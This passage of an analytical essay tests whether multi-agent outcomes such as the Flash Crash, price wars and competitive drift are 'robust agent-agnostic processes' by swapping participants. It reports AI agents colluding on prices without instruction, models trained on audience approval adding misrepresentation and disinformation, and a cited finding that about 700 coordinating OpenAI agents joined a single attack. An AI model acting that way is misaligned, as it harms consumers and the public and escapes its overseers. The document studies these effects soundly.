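An accident among many agents also doesn't have to be a RAAP. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes "accidental steering", in which several agents together push a system past a limit that none of them could reach alone. Beyond that limit, actions that used to help them become harmful. Suppose ten coastal farms each pump one unit of groundwater, and seawater enters the wells if the total goes above 8. If a farmer who doesn't irrigate takes over one farm, the total is 9 and the wells still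 turn salty. If the limit were 9, the same replacement would prevent the damage. In both cases no farm could cause the damage alone, but only in the second is each farm necessary for it. The replacement test is about necessity, so an accident with many contributors can pass or fail it.

### Does it start again?

Flash War doesn't give readers enough information to call deterrence a RAAP. No government in the story ever withdraws its threat, so readers can't tell whether a later government would restore it. The restart test addresses this kind of gap by interrupting the process and having other participants take over, to see whether it resumes. The replacement test swaps agents while the process is running, whereas the restart test also removes the momentum the process has built up.

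Granovetter's riot would usually not recur with a different crowd. If 100 new people are drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, Granovetter's calculation gives a 37 per cent chance that the crowd has no instigator (threshold 0), and a 14 per cent chance that it has one instigator but nobody with threshold 1. At most one person therefore riots in about half of such crowds. In a city where only thresholds from 0 to 49 occur, that happens in about 17 per cent of crowds.

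A process may also take time to resume. If a temporary rule made all ten firms check and then expired, an observer who looked only at the periods before a firm first skipped its checks would wrongly conclude that the rule had solved the problem.

A real interruption occurred during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash and reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the main account from that report and add their own analysis of trading records.

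At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading grew busier. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

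At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange designed the safeguard to prevent chains of stop orders, which turn into sales when the price falls to a preset level and so push the price down further. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 they had almost recovered.

So the fall didn't restart in the E-mini, even though the fund still had more than half of its intended sale to make when trading halted. That is what one would expect if the runaway feedback depended on uninterrupted trading. However, the halt also changed the rules, which weakens this evidence. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade, and the market then reopened with an auction. Nothing controlled for changes in who was trading, either. Fresh buyers, the auction or time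 to think might each explain the recovery.

The halt covered the E-mini, but some individual shares and funds kept falling after 2:45 as sellers found few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level.

It is also unclear how much the traders' identities mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, firms that trade very actively all day and hold little overnight. As prices fell, their trading followed price changes much as it had on the previous three days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the smaller market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, big sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than big buyers bought. Swapping one of these firms for a similar one would hardly have changed that imbalance.

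Replacing the fund might well have changed the Flash Crash. Its position in the E-mini changed more that day than any other trader's had in a day since the beginning of the year, and a program that slowed down as prices fell would have put less pressure on the market. Considered as a single afternoon's collapse, the Flash Crash therefore probably fails the replacement test. Chilton (2010), speaking as a CFTC commissioner in *Crash Cart*, said there was "no one culprit". This is compatible with failing the test, because Granovetter's first crowd also has no one culprit, yet each of its 100 people is indispensable.

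Even the role of the high-frequency traders is unsettled. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell further. In a draft dated May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The abstract of the published version omits both claims and states only that the firms' trading pattern did not change. Trading records cannot show what different traders would have done in their place.

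The better candidate for a RAAP is the market's limited capacity to absorb a sudden wave of sales, which made the crash possible. Staying in the market all day is costly, so firms that stand between buyers and sellers keep that capacity small. The E-mini's rules did not require anyone to keep buying, and competition for trading speed rewarded quick exits. Different firms under the same rules might leave the market just as thin. In October 2014 a sudden swing hit the market for US government debt, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal".

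This may be a restart, in another market with partly different participants. But it is only one later event, and the Treasury market had its own rules. To judge whether thin markets keep returning regardless of who trades, researchers would need to compare many large sell orders from before and after the leading firms changed, including orders that the market absorbed without trouble.

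## How does such a process differ from a group that pursues a goal?

An orchestra can replace its second oboist at the interval and still finish the concert, because the substitute and the other players all intend to finish it. The orchestra therefore passes the replacement test. Critch is worried about outcomes that still happen when participants are replaced, even though nobody intends them. The replacement test alone can't distinguish these from outcomes that a determined group brings about.

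In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch declines to count RAAPs as agents because doing so "would introduce more confusion than it's worth". For readers who want to treat them as agents anyway, he offers an informal definition. An agent R is a RAAP running on other agents, its hosts, if it meets two conditions. R's "Cartesian boundary", the line between an agent and its environment, must cut across the hosts' boundaries, and R must tend to keep functioning if somebody interferes with the part of it that one host carries out.

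A firm meets both conditions. Its boundary includes an accountant's work from nine to five, but not her marriage or her vote. If she falls ill for a month, a colleague does the accounts.

The definition assumes that R is an agent and states when R runs on other agents. It doesn't say what makes R an agent, so deciding whether competition is one requires a separate test. Things that clearly aren't agents also meet the two conditions. A traffic jam, for example, depends on each driver only through their braking, and it can last for hours while cars leave at the front and join at the back. Critch thought the definition might suggest research ideas but advised against using it to interpret his post, so his argument doesn't depend on it.

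### Tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that whether a system is an agent depends on how best to explain it. An observer can take a physical stance and explain a planet's path by the forces on it, or an intentional stance and explain a cat's path by what the cat believes and wants. Something counts as an agent if its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to reach an objective. This test is broad enough that even water might pass, since saying that it wants to run downhill predicts its movement fairly well.

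*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the two stances as rival hypotheses about a system. An observer describes a "device" by stating which output follows which input, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. The observer then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence, to work out the probability of each hypothesis from the system's behaviour alone. The paper illustrates this with an object moving around a toy grid.

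In a much simplified version, the object takes five steps. Each time, only one of four possible directions would bring it closer to a lamp, and it moves in that direction. A device that moves at random would do this about once in 1,000 tries. An agent that heads for the lamp but slips one time in ten would do it 59 per cent of the time. An observer who initially saw a 1 per cent chance that the object was an agent should now be about 86 per cent sure. But if the lamp is directly to the right, a device that always moves right fits the five steps even better, and the observer can't rule it out until somebody moves the lamp.

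Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, build on that kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. They object that a method based only on actual behaviour may classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, describing its goal can't be shorter than describing the choice. A firm fits their definition because it would set another price if its customers became more sensitive to price and it learned of the change. The rock doesn't, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

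The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square nine times in ten, and the floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. Going right wins the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, the mouse will start going left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice reverses three moves in four, the mouse will also go left, because that usually takes it to the right.

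Kenton and colleagues cut causal links to find out what the mouse is trying to get. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should stop responding to the cheese too. The second cut matters because many things respond to changes, but not in order to bring about a result.

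Whether a thermostat counts as an agent on this definition depends on whether the process that created it is included. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its creation process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by trial and error. The training process would produce a different system in a different world, while the finished system usually keeps doing what it learned.

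In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as having some representation of how things are, some motivation about how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group can qualify if its organisation gives it such attitudes and keeps them reasonably consistent. This is stricter than Dennett's test as it applies to water, since something in the group must function as beliefs and desires.

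### Reaching a target without an agent

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, requires much less. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points, its basin of attraction, to a small set of target states, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls back down after a push. A satellite doesn't, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit. Neither does a capped bottle of water, because although the water stays inside, a drop placed outside has no tendency to return.

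A RAAP with a control loop is an optimizing system in this sense, and the disturbances it can absorb include the replacement of its participants. The ten-firm industry qualifies because firms go back to skipping the check after somebody makes most of them do it. The coin-tossing firms are like the bottle. Their outcome was likely no matter who took part, but nothing would restore it if something disturbed it.

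Flint's account also doesn't require an agent responsible for the outcome. In his example, a tree keeps growing toward full size after its trunk is cut, yet it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. He thinks people expect a central mind behind such behaviour because they project their picture of themselves onto the world. Critch similarly advises looking for control loops outside the usual set of actors.

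On Flint's account, an agent enables a system to absorb more kinds of disturbance. Flint imagines a barrier across the valley. The ball on its own stops at the barrier, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lifts it over. The robot also makes the system easier to redirect, because a tiny change to its memory could give it another destination, while no tiny change would send the unaided ball somewhere else. Flint regards the difference between ball and robot as one of degree. Kenton and colleagues object that his definition doesn't settle which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its surroundings. The barrier is still useful for comparing a RAAP with a group, because someone can block the usual route to an outcome and watch for a new one.

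The three cases that matter most here give different results: the walk to the restaurant, a firm whose staff come and go, and competitive pressure.

| Test | Walkers | Firm with staff turnover | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to its course after a disturbance (Flint) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the ten-firm industry |
| A goal describes it better than a mechanism does (Orseau and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
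| Would act differently if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Only if it includes the firms' own choices |
| Has joint beliefs and goals and keeps them consistent (List and Pettit) | A few, for one evening | Yes, through its procedures | No |

### The walkers have a plan

Critch's opening example, people walking to a restaurant, may be a group agent. If the walkers find a street closed, they take another. If one learns by phone that the restaurant has shut, they eat elsewhere or go home. They act differently because their actions would now have different effects.

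The walkers have what philosophers call a shared intention. Margaret Gilbert made walking together her standard case of a social group in a 1990 essay. She argued that if two people are out for a walk together and one draws ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, whereas two people who merely happen to walk side by side owe each other nothing. Critch's distracted walker hurries back for a reason of this kind, since she intends to have dinner with the others.

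In the example, the people at the front and back trade places, but nobody joins from outside. If a stranger on his way to the station took the distracted walker's place, he would walk to the station, and if strangers replaced everyone, nobody would eat. So the example shows that who leads matters little, but the outcome still depends heavily on what the walkers want.

Critch could answer that a fair substitute for one of the friends is another friend who has accepted the invitation, just as a fair substitute for a chief executive is someone who might get the job. The example would then still count as a RAAP, but the shared goal would be part of its structure. The Production Web has no such shared goal, since no board, bank or ministry in it wants humans to lose control. The shared goal would also explain why talking the whole group out of dinner can be easier than persuading one member, since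 the friends have a common plan that they can revise together.

A worn path across a lawn is a closer small-scale example of the processes that worry Critch. People cut the corner between a gate and a door, the grass dies, and more people follow the bare strip. Any set of hurried people would produce the path, though none of them intends to and all of them may dislike the mud.

### The firm survives its staff

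A firm, like competition, passes the replacement test. Suppose it makes a product for 2 a unit and sells 100 units minus 10 for every 1 it charges. Its best price is 6, at which it sells 40 units for a profit of 160. If customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that sales fall by 20 for every 1 it charges, nobody buys at 6 and the best price is 3.50. Any competent pricing manager would make this change, because the firm has a procedure for pursuing profit that includes finding out when the old price has stopped working.

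List and Pettit's account shows how such a procedure can give the firm views of its own. Three directors have agreed to launch a product only if it is both legal and profitable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is legal but unprofitable, and Carla thinks it is profitable but illegal. One majority thinks it is legal and another thinks it is profitable, but a third opposes the launch. If the directors decide every question by majority vote, the firm's positions will be inconsistent. They can avoid this by voting only on legality and profitability and letting those two results decide the launch, but the firm will then launch a product that two of its three directors oppose.

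So Critch's informal definition fits the firm better than it fits competition. The firm has a boundary that cuts across its members, it keeps going without any one of them, and it is an agent under all three definitions. Firms are still a suitable topic for Critch, but surviving turnover is not evidence that a group lacks a goal. A harm that persists through many changes of staff could come from a company's policy, and the obvious remedy would then be to change that policy. This remedy isn't available for competition, which has no policy to change.

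### Does competition adjust its means?

In the ten-firm industry, where a check costs 4 and the lowest earner closes each period, suppose nine firms check and one skips. This time the government issues licences that require every new firm to pay for the check. Each newcomer still models itself on the skipper, but it has to check. The industry therefore stays at nine checkers and one skipper, even though one firm is replaced every period.

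A group that wanted every firm to skip the checks would notice that its method had failed and try another, such as challenging the licences in court or helping existing checkers to change their practice. Closing and copying carry on as before, like the thermostat with the rewired heater. The industry moves towards skipping again only if some firm, for its own profit, finds a way round the licence, perhaps by buying an old company instead of founding a new one, and closing and copying then spread that method.

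Competition selects among the things that firms try. With enough firms, this can be hard to tell from a deliberate search. If each firm has an independent 1 in 100 chance per period of finding a way around a barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given period is about 10 per cent with ten firms and over 99.9 per cent with a thousand. An observer of the larger industry would see firms get around each new barrier almost at once and might reasonably suspect a plan.

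Selection still misses routes that a planner would take. If the way round costs 5 now and brings in 20 later, a checker that pays for it keeps only 1, comes last and closes before the money arrives. A group with a goal could support the checker until then. Investors often do this for real companies, but they act on a forecast, so the planning comes from them rather than from selection.

Critch's three slow versions of the Production Web fit this description. Participants make every adjustment for their own reasons, from the companies' move to digital currencies to the governments' looser rules. Critch writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" which version occurs, and the quotation marks are his. Competition would show evidence of a goal if it changed its method after a setback that all the participants had failed to get around, but this never happens in the stories.

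Kenton and colleagues offer a serious reply. In a common design for training AI, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic tries only to predict well, and the actor just follows its advice. Yet a coarser model that treats the pair as a single agent trying to influence the reward is also accurate, and an analyst who looked only at the critic's goal would miss that influence. Perhaps ten firms make up one agent in the same way, since a levy of 5 on skipping checks moves the industry toward checking, provided that at least one firm already checks.

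It is hard to name a goal that the process pursues. The goal can't be the industry's total earnings. Suppose each firm that skips the check creates bad publicity that costs all ten firms 1 each. If every firm checks, each earns 6. A lone skipper earns 9 while the others earn 5, so skipping spreads as before, and once all ten skip, each earns nothing. An agent that cared about total earnings would not have moved the industry from 60 to 0. The goal "adopt whichever practice earns more" does predict the drift, but it only restates the rule about closing and copying. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, describing the process as an agent has no advantage here over describing it as a device.

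This argument is weaker for real economies than for ten identical firms. Central banks, industry bodies and large investors look ahead, and some of them steer economic activity. The more of this planning and steering we count as part of "competition", the stronger the case for calling competition an agent, and the less it resembles the impersonal pressure in Critch's stories.

### When everybody wants something else

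We can distinguish the cases more clearly by imagining that every member changes their mind than by imagining that the members are replaced. If all the walkers decide they would rather have noodles, they go for noodles. If a firm's owners and directors all want to leave the tobacco trade, the firm leaves it.

The ten managers all skip checking and earn nothing, though they would all prefer an industry in which everyone checks and earns 6. Sharing that preference isn't enough, because a manager earns 3 more by skipping than by checking, whatever the other nine do, and one who checks alone comes last and goes out of business. They need some way to hold one another to checking, such as a contract that fines each skipper 5.

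With the contract in place, the managers have a joint plan and a means of enforcing it, which makes them much more like the walkers. A RAAP can therefore turn into a group agent, for good or ill. In the fast version of the Production Web, the three organisations that divide the Earth among themselves have become a group agent by the end. AI agents can also form something nearer to a shared pursuit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had used a common message board to help one another and that about 700 of them had joined a single attack.

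## What happens in experiments when agents are swapped and the rules kept?

Economists ran something close to the replacement test long before Critch proposed the RAAP, using the continuous double auction, the format of most major financial markets. Buyers can announce a bid and sellers an asking price at any moment, and a trade happens as soon as the two cross. Cliff (2021), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, traces the method to experiments Vernon Smith published in 1962. Smith gave each participant a private limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. Even with only a few traders, prices settled near the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer.

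### Markets full of random bidders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, kept this auction and replaced the people with programs. All the programs quoted random prices, and none remembered or learned anything. The "constrained" programs never quoted a price at which they would lose money, while the "unconstrained" ones ignored that limit.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is the sum of all traders' gains as a percentage of the largest sum possible. For example, a buyer with a limit of 10 who pays 8 gains 2, and a seller with a limit of 5 who gets 8 gains 3. Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different supply and demand, and *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the averages.

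| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained programs | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Constrained programs | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

Over the five markets, the constrained programs averaged 98.7 per cent efficiency and the people 97.6 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

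A small invented market helps explain why random bidding does so well. Three buyers will pay at most 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers will accept at least 3, 5 and 7. The best outcome is for the buyers at 10 and 8 to trade with the sellers at 3 and 5, in either pairing, for a total gain of 10. If the third buyer and seller also trade, the total gain is 9. As long as nobody trades at a loss and trading continues until no one can make another trade without a loss, the total can only be 9 or 10, so even random bidders do well.

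If a buyer with a limit of 1 and a seller with a limit of 12 join the market, neither will ever trade as long as everyone respects the limits. If everyone ignores the limits and all eight trade, the total gain is minus 2. That may be why the unconstrained programs did tolerably in some of Gode and Sunder's markets and terribly in one.

Whether the auction passes the replacement test depends on whether the rule against trading at a loss belongs to the market's structure or to the traders. If it belongs to the structure, the auction passes, because efficiency held up in all five markets when random bidders replaced people. If it belongs to the traders, the auction clearly fails, because replacing programs bound by the rule with unbound ones cut average efficiency from 98.7 to 78.3 per cent. Gode and Sunder treat the rule as market discipline. But each trader's limit is private, and nothing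 in the auction's own rules keeps a buyer from overpaying. Outside the laboratory, lenders and bankruptcy courts impose that discipline, usually after the trade.

The price result was weaker. Within each day's trading, the constrained programs' prices drifted towards equilibrium, because buyers with high limits and sellers with low ones tend to trade first, which narrows the price range for everyone left. But Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) that the average price can still be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and they could predict the size of the gap from probabilities alone. Random traders deal at prices where the range of possible bids overlaps the range of possible asks. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), the supply and demand curves in Gode and Sunder's five markets happened to centre that overlap on the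 equilibrium price.

Suppose instead that every seller will accept as little as 50, every buyer will pay up to 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Sellers who want a sale should undercut one another until the price is close to 50. Random bidders don't deliberately undercut anyone, so they trade at any price between 50 and 100.

Replacing the traders also changed how the gains were divided. As Cliff notes, Gode and Sunder reported that individual profits were further from their theoretical values among the programs than among people. Cliff and Bruten then built slightly smarter programs, which raise or lower their profit margins depending on which recent offers were accepted. In some cases, the spread of profits among these programs was about a tenth of that among the random bidders. So markets still realise most of the available gains when random bidders replace people, but traders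 need to learn a little for prices to be near equilibrium and for profits to be divided as theory predicts.

An auction that works well with random traders can become less efficient with cleverer ones. In a 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, 30 trading programs competed for prizes. The winner, by Todd Kaplan, waited until a bid and an asking price were close and then took the deal. Researchers later let the more profitable strategies multiply. Kaplan's program beat the others while the mix was roughly even, but efficiency fell once its copies were the majority, and the population went through repeated ups and downs. This is probably because someone has to make the offers that the waiting programs accept.

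In 2001, researchers at IBM put people and trading programs into the same auction. Efficiency was about what earlier experiments had found, but the programs earned roughly 20 per cent more than the people. Anyone who tracked only efficiency would have missed this gap. Of the trading experiments, this one most resembles the Production Web, where goods stay plentiful while people lose their place in the economy.

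### High prices that nobody programmed

Around 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors ran an experiment in which the sellers were programs that set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to estimate what each choice will eventually earn. Nobody had programmed them to collude, but they came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, according to *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026).

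Some invented figures show how that can happen. Two shops each earn 8 per period if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Suppose each shop's program has learned to repeat whatever its rival charged last time. A shop that cuts its price once and then raises it again earns 10 and then 2, a total of 12, instead of the 16 it would have earned by keeping the price high. A shop that cuts its price and stays low earns 10 and then 5, a total of 15, and falls another 3 behind every period after that. Both programs therefore keep the price high.

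The high price depends on how each program has learned to respond to the other. A program that trained with a different rival may respond to price cuts differently or not at all. In 2022 Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn reported that the collusion breaks down when the programs meet rivals they did not train with, even though the market and the type of program stay the same. This sort of collusion is specific to the pair that learned it. If both programs kept learning after the swap, they might learn to collude again, so a test that freezes them could understate how durable high prices are.

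The program's design also matters. Karten and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) in which design choices alone could determine whether prices ended up at the competitive or the monopoly level.

Later studies put language models in charge of the firms, with differing results. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language-model agents chose how much of several goods to sell. Without being told to collude, the agents learned to divide the markets between them, which held prices above the competitive level. In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs's contest between AI-run vending businesses, leading models formed price cartels. Karten and colleagues found instead that firms undercut one another until most of them failed. Because the three settings have different rules, these results don't show what happens when only the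 agents are swapped. But they make it hard to claim that language models in a market will always collude or always undercut one another.

### Five firms and a price war

In the simulation that Karten and colleagues call "The Crash", five firms sell one product for 365 simulated days. A language model runs each firm and chooses its price and how much to stock every day. An average of 30 customers a day look for the product. Each one checks a few firms, picked at random, and buys from the cheapest. A unit costs the firm 1. Every day the firm also pays 2 in overheads and a tax of 5 per cent on its cash, which starts at 500. A firm whose cash drops below zero closes permanently.

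With each customer comparing three firms, Karten and colleagues ran the market three times for each of three models, giving each model 15 firms in total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash bankrupted 13 of its firms, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 bankrupted 10, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 bankrupted none. After price wars left only one Gemini firm, it raised its price to 3.42 times cost, while Sonnet's five firms kept charging about 1.94 times cost.

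Swapping the models reversed the outcome even though the rules and incentives stayed the same, so on this evidence the crash is not a RAAP. The evidence is limited, though. Each model ran 15 firms, but one firm's price cut drags down the other four in its market, so the effective sample is three markets per model.

Karten and colleagues also varied the number of firms each customer compares, and here the models mattered much less. The rules mostly explain why. Suppose the five firms charge five different prices, all have enough stock, and 30 customers arrive.

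| Firm | Sales if customers see one firm | Sales if they compare three | Sales if they compare all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second cheapest | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third cheapest | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth cheapest | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dearest | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that buys and sells nothing runs out of cash in about 51 days because of overheads and tax. So when customers compare all five firms, four of them have less than two months to match or beat the lowest price. When customers compare only three, the pressure is weaker at first but grows as firms close, because once three are left, every customer compares the whole market.

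Karten and colleagues also varied the number of "stabilizing firms", which were instructed to keep their price above cost whatever competitors did, and to look back over their own best days before deciding. When each customer saw only one firm, having three stabilizing firms out of five held bankruptcies to between 13 and 20 per cent for all three models. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms failed under every model, even when all five were stabilizing. Each firm was told to hold its own price, but nothing led the five to hold the same one, so the cheapest could still take all the customers.

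The rules determine whether the crash depends on who runs the firms. When customers compare everything, firms fail whichever of the three models is in charge, with or without stabilizing instructions. When customers compare three firms, the outcome ranges from no bankruptcies to near-total collapse, depending on the model. Under that middle rule, the stabilizing instructions did not reliably prevent bankruptcies. Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7 per cent only when all five firms followed them. GPT's was above 80 per cent with three stabilizing firms, higher than with none, although with so few runs the rise may be due to chance.

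Instructions are a light intervention, so Karten and colleagues also trained an agent for the role. They used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, in markets where its competitors were fixed copies of the untrained model. As more firms survived, the training procedure reduced the number of stabilizing firms in the market, at times to three out of five. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and the price settled close to 2. Among the untrained competitors, the share that survived rose from zero to 68 per cent.

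In the ten-firm industry, a committed checker came last and closed after one period. Here, a committed price-holder keeps its rivals in business, probably because it ends the downward spiral that would have ruined them. Unlike paying for a check, holding a price above cost can be profitable if some customers don't see a cheaper offer.

The result is less impressive than it sounds. The competitors in training never adapted, so none of them learned to exploit a firm that wouldn't follow a price cut. Each training market also lasted only 32 days, a much easier test than lasting 365. If those markets used the same starting cash and charges as the main experiment, a firm that did nothing would have ended with about 65 of its original 500 in cash and counted as a survivor.

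Karten and colleagues also scored 20 models on a combined measure of market stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit, with each component scaled against the best model's result. Larger models did not reliably rank higher. Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and the larger Gemma 3 27B scored 0.35, while the small trained model came first with 0.79. These differences are too large for the structure alone to have determined the results.

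Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market, in which twelve seller identities face twelve buyers. One dishonest seller controls several of the identities, advertises bad cars as good ones, and drops an identity when its reputation collapses. Gemini 3 Flash ran all the sellers, while the model behind the buyers was swapped. With three false identities, the dishonest seller took under 5 per cent of revenue whichever model ran the buyers. With nine, it took between 10 and 17 per cent, depending on the model. Sonnet let more dishonest sales through than Gemini did, although its firms had all survived in the other market when customers compared three of them, so a model that is a safe choice for one role can be a worse choice for another.

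### Learning from what wins

El and Zou (2025) named *Moloch's Bargain* after the demon in Scott Alexander's essay and tested one of the essay's themes, that competition wears away whatever doesn't help to win. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model wrote two sales pitches for each real Amazon product description, two campaign statements for each congressional candidate's biography, or two social media posts for each news article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different backgrounds, who chose between the two messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

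This is another form of the imitation loop from the ten-firm industry, because what won gets copied and the rest disappears. El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and had a different model, GPT-4o, look for five kinds of harmful content.

The trained models won slightly more often, and most also misbehaved slightly more often. After Llama was trained with the variant method, its sales pitches beat the untrained model's in 55.9 per cent of comparisons, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 per cent of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. The paper's abstract gives more striking pairs of figures for sales and elections, but each pair combines one trained model's gain with another's harm.

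Relative increases look large because the starting rates are low. Under the basic training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent, from roughly 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024. Its win rate rose by only 0.08 percentage points, so the training process itself may account for some of the increase in misrepresentation. Training more models on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of training from the effect of selecting winners.

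El and Zou made three swaps relevant to the replacement test, changing the model, the training method and the audience. The first audience was described by biographies, and the second by demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether the person lives in a town). The combinations gave eight trained models per task. In all of them, El and Zou kept the rule that the majority's favourite becomes the training example.

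| Harm | Trained models in which it rose, out of 8 | Average change, biographical audience | Average change, demographic audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 8 | +29% | +18% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 8 | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | 7 | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 5 | +22% | −6% |
| Disinformation on social media | 3 | +71% | +9% |

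Misrepresentation and populism rose with every model, method and audience El and Zou used, so these are the harms most likely to come from the selection rule. They suggest that exaggeration and populism appeal to almost any audience, while the other harms depend on the audience. I find that plausible but untested. The average for disinformation on social media is close to meaningless because it combines a near-tripling in Qwen with a fall in Llama. Llama's posts became more accurate and still won more often than before, so training a model to win an audience's approval does not always make it less accurate.

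It is debatable whether populist rhetoric should count as a harm, and El and Zou partly acknowledge this by granting that populism can reflect real public feeling. Otherwise, the detection of harmful content was fairly reliable. GPT-4o mostly agreed with human labels on 100 examples. It did worst on encouragement of unsafe behaviour, where it missed four of ten cases.

### Biases that only groups show

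Testing agents one at a time can miss biases that appear only in groups. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), as reported by Pierucci and colleagues, found that populations of language-model agents with no central coordinator developed shared conventions, along with collective biases that the individual agents did not have in isolation.

An invented example shows how a group can develop a bias that tests of single agents miss. Agents meet in random pairs, and each says A or B, hoping to match the other. An agent with no history says A half the time, so a test of single agents finds no preference. After a mismatch, an agent that said B switches to A 30 per cent of the time, while an agent that said A switches to B only 20 per cent of the time. In a large group that starts evenly split, the share saying A rises to 52.5 per cent after one round of meetings and 55 per cent after two, and keeps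 rising until everyone says A. The agents were biased from the start, but only in how they react to a mismatch, which never happens when an agent is tested alone.

Swapping in more copies of the same model would change nothing here, but replacing the whole group with copies of a model that reacts the opposite way would make B the convention.

Pierucci and colleagues ran an experiment that varied the surroundings rather than the agents. Language-model agents with no memory repeatedly browsed a feed of 48 news items and chose which to endorse. The researchers reshuffled the feed at every visit, and varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements and whether those endorsements were genuine or planted. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items, however popular the lower ones appeared. Among those first few, a visible endorsement improved an item's chances, but many endorsements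 helped no more than a few.

We can read this as a replacement test that swaps the news items. Any item gained attention when it landed at the top and lost it when it dropped to the bottom. Pierucci and colleagues point out that whoever controls the ranking could therefore steer every agent at once. They don't establish whether a different model would have read further down the page.

### From a simulated market to an economy

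A single swap that changes the outcome refutes the claim that a set of rules produces the same outcome whoever takes part. Sonnet's five solvent firms refute it for a market with three-way comparisons. Confirming such a claim is much harder, because three models that fail in the same way are only three of many, and similar training may have made them alike.

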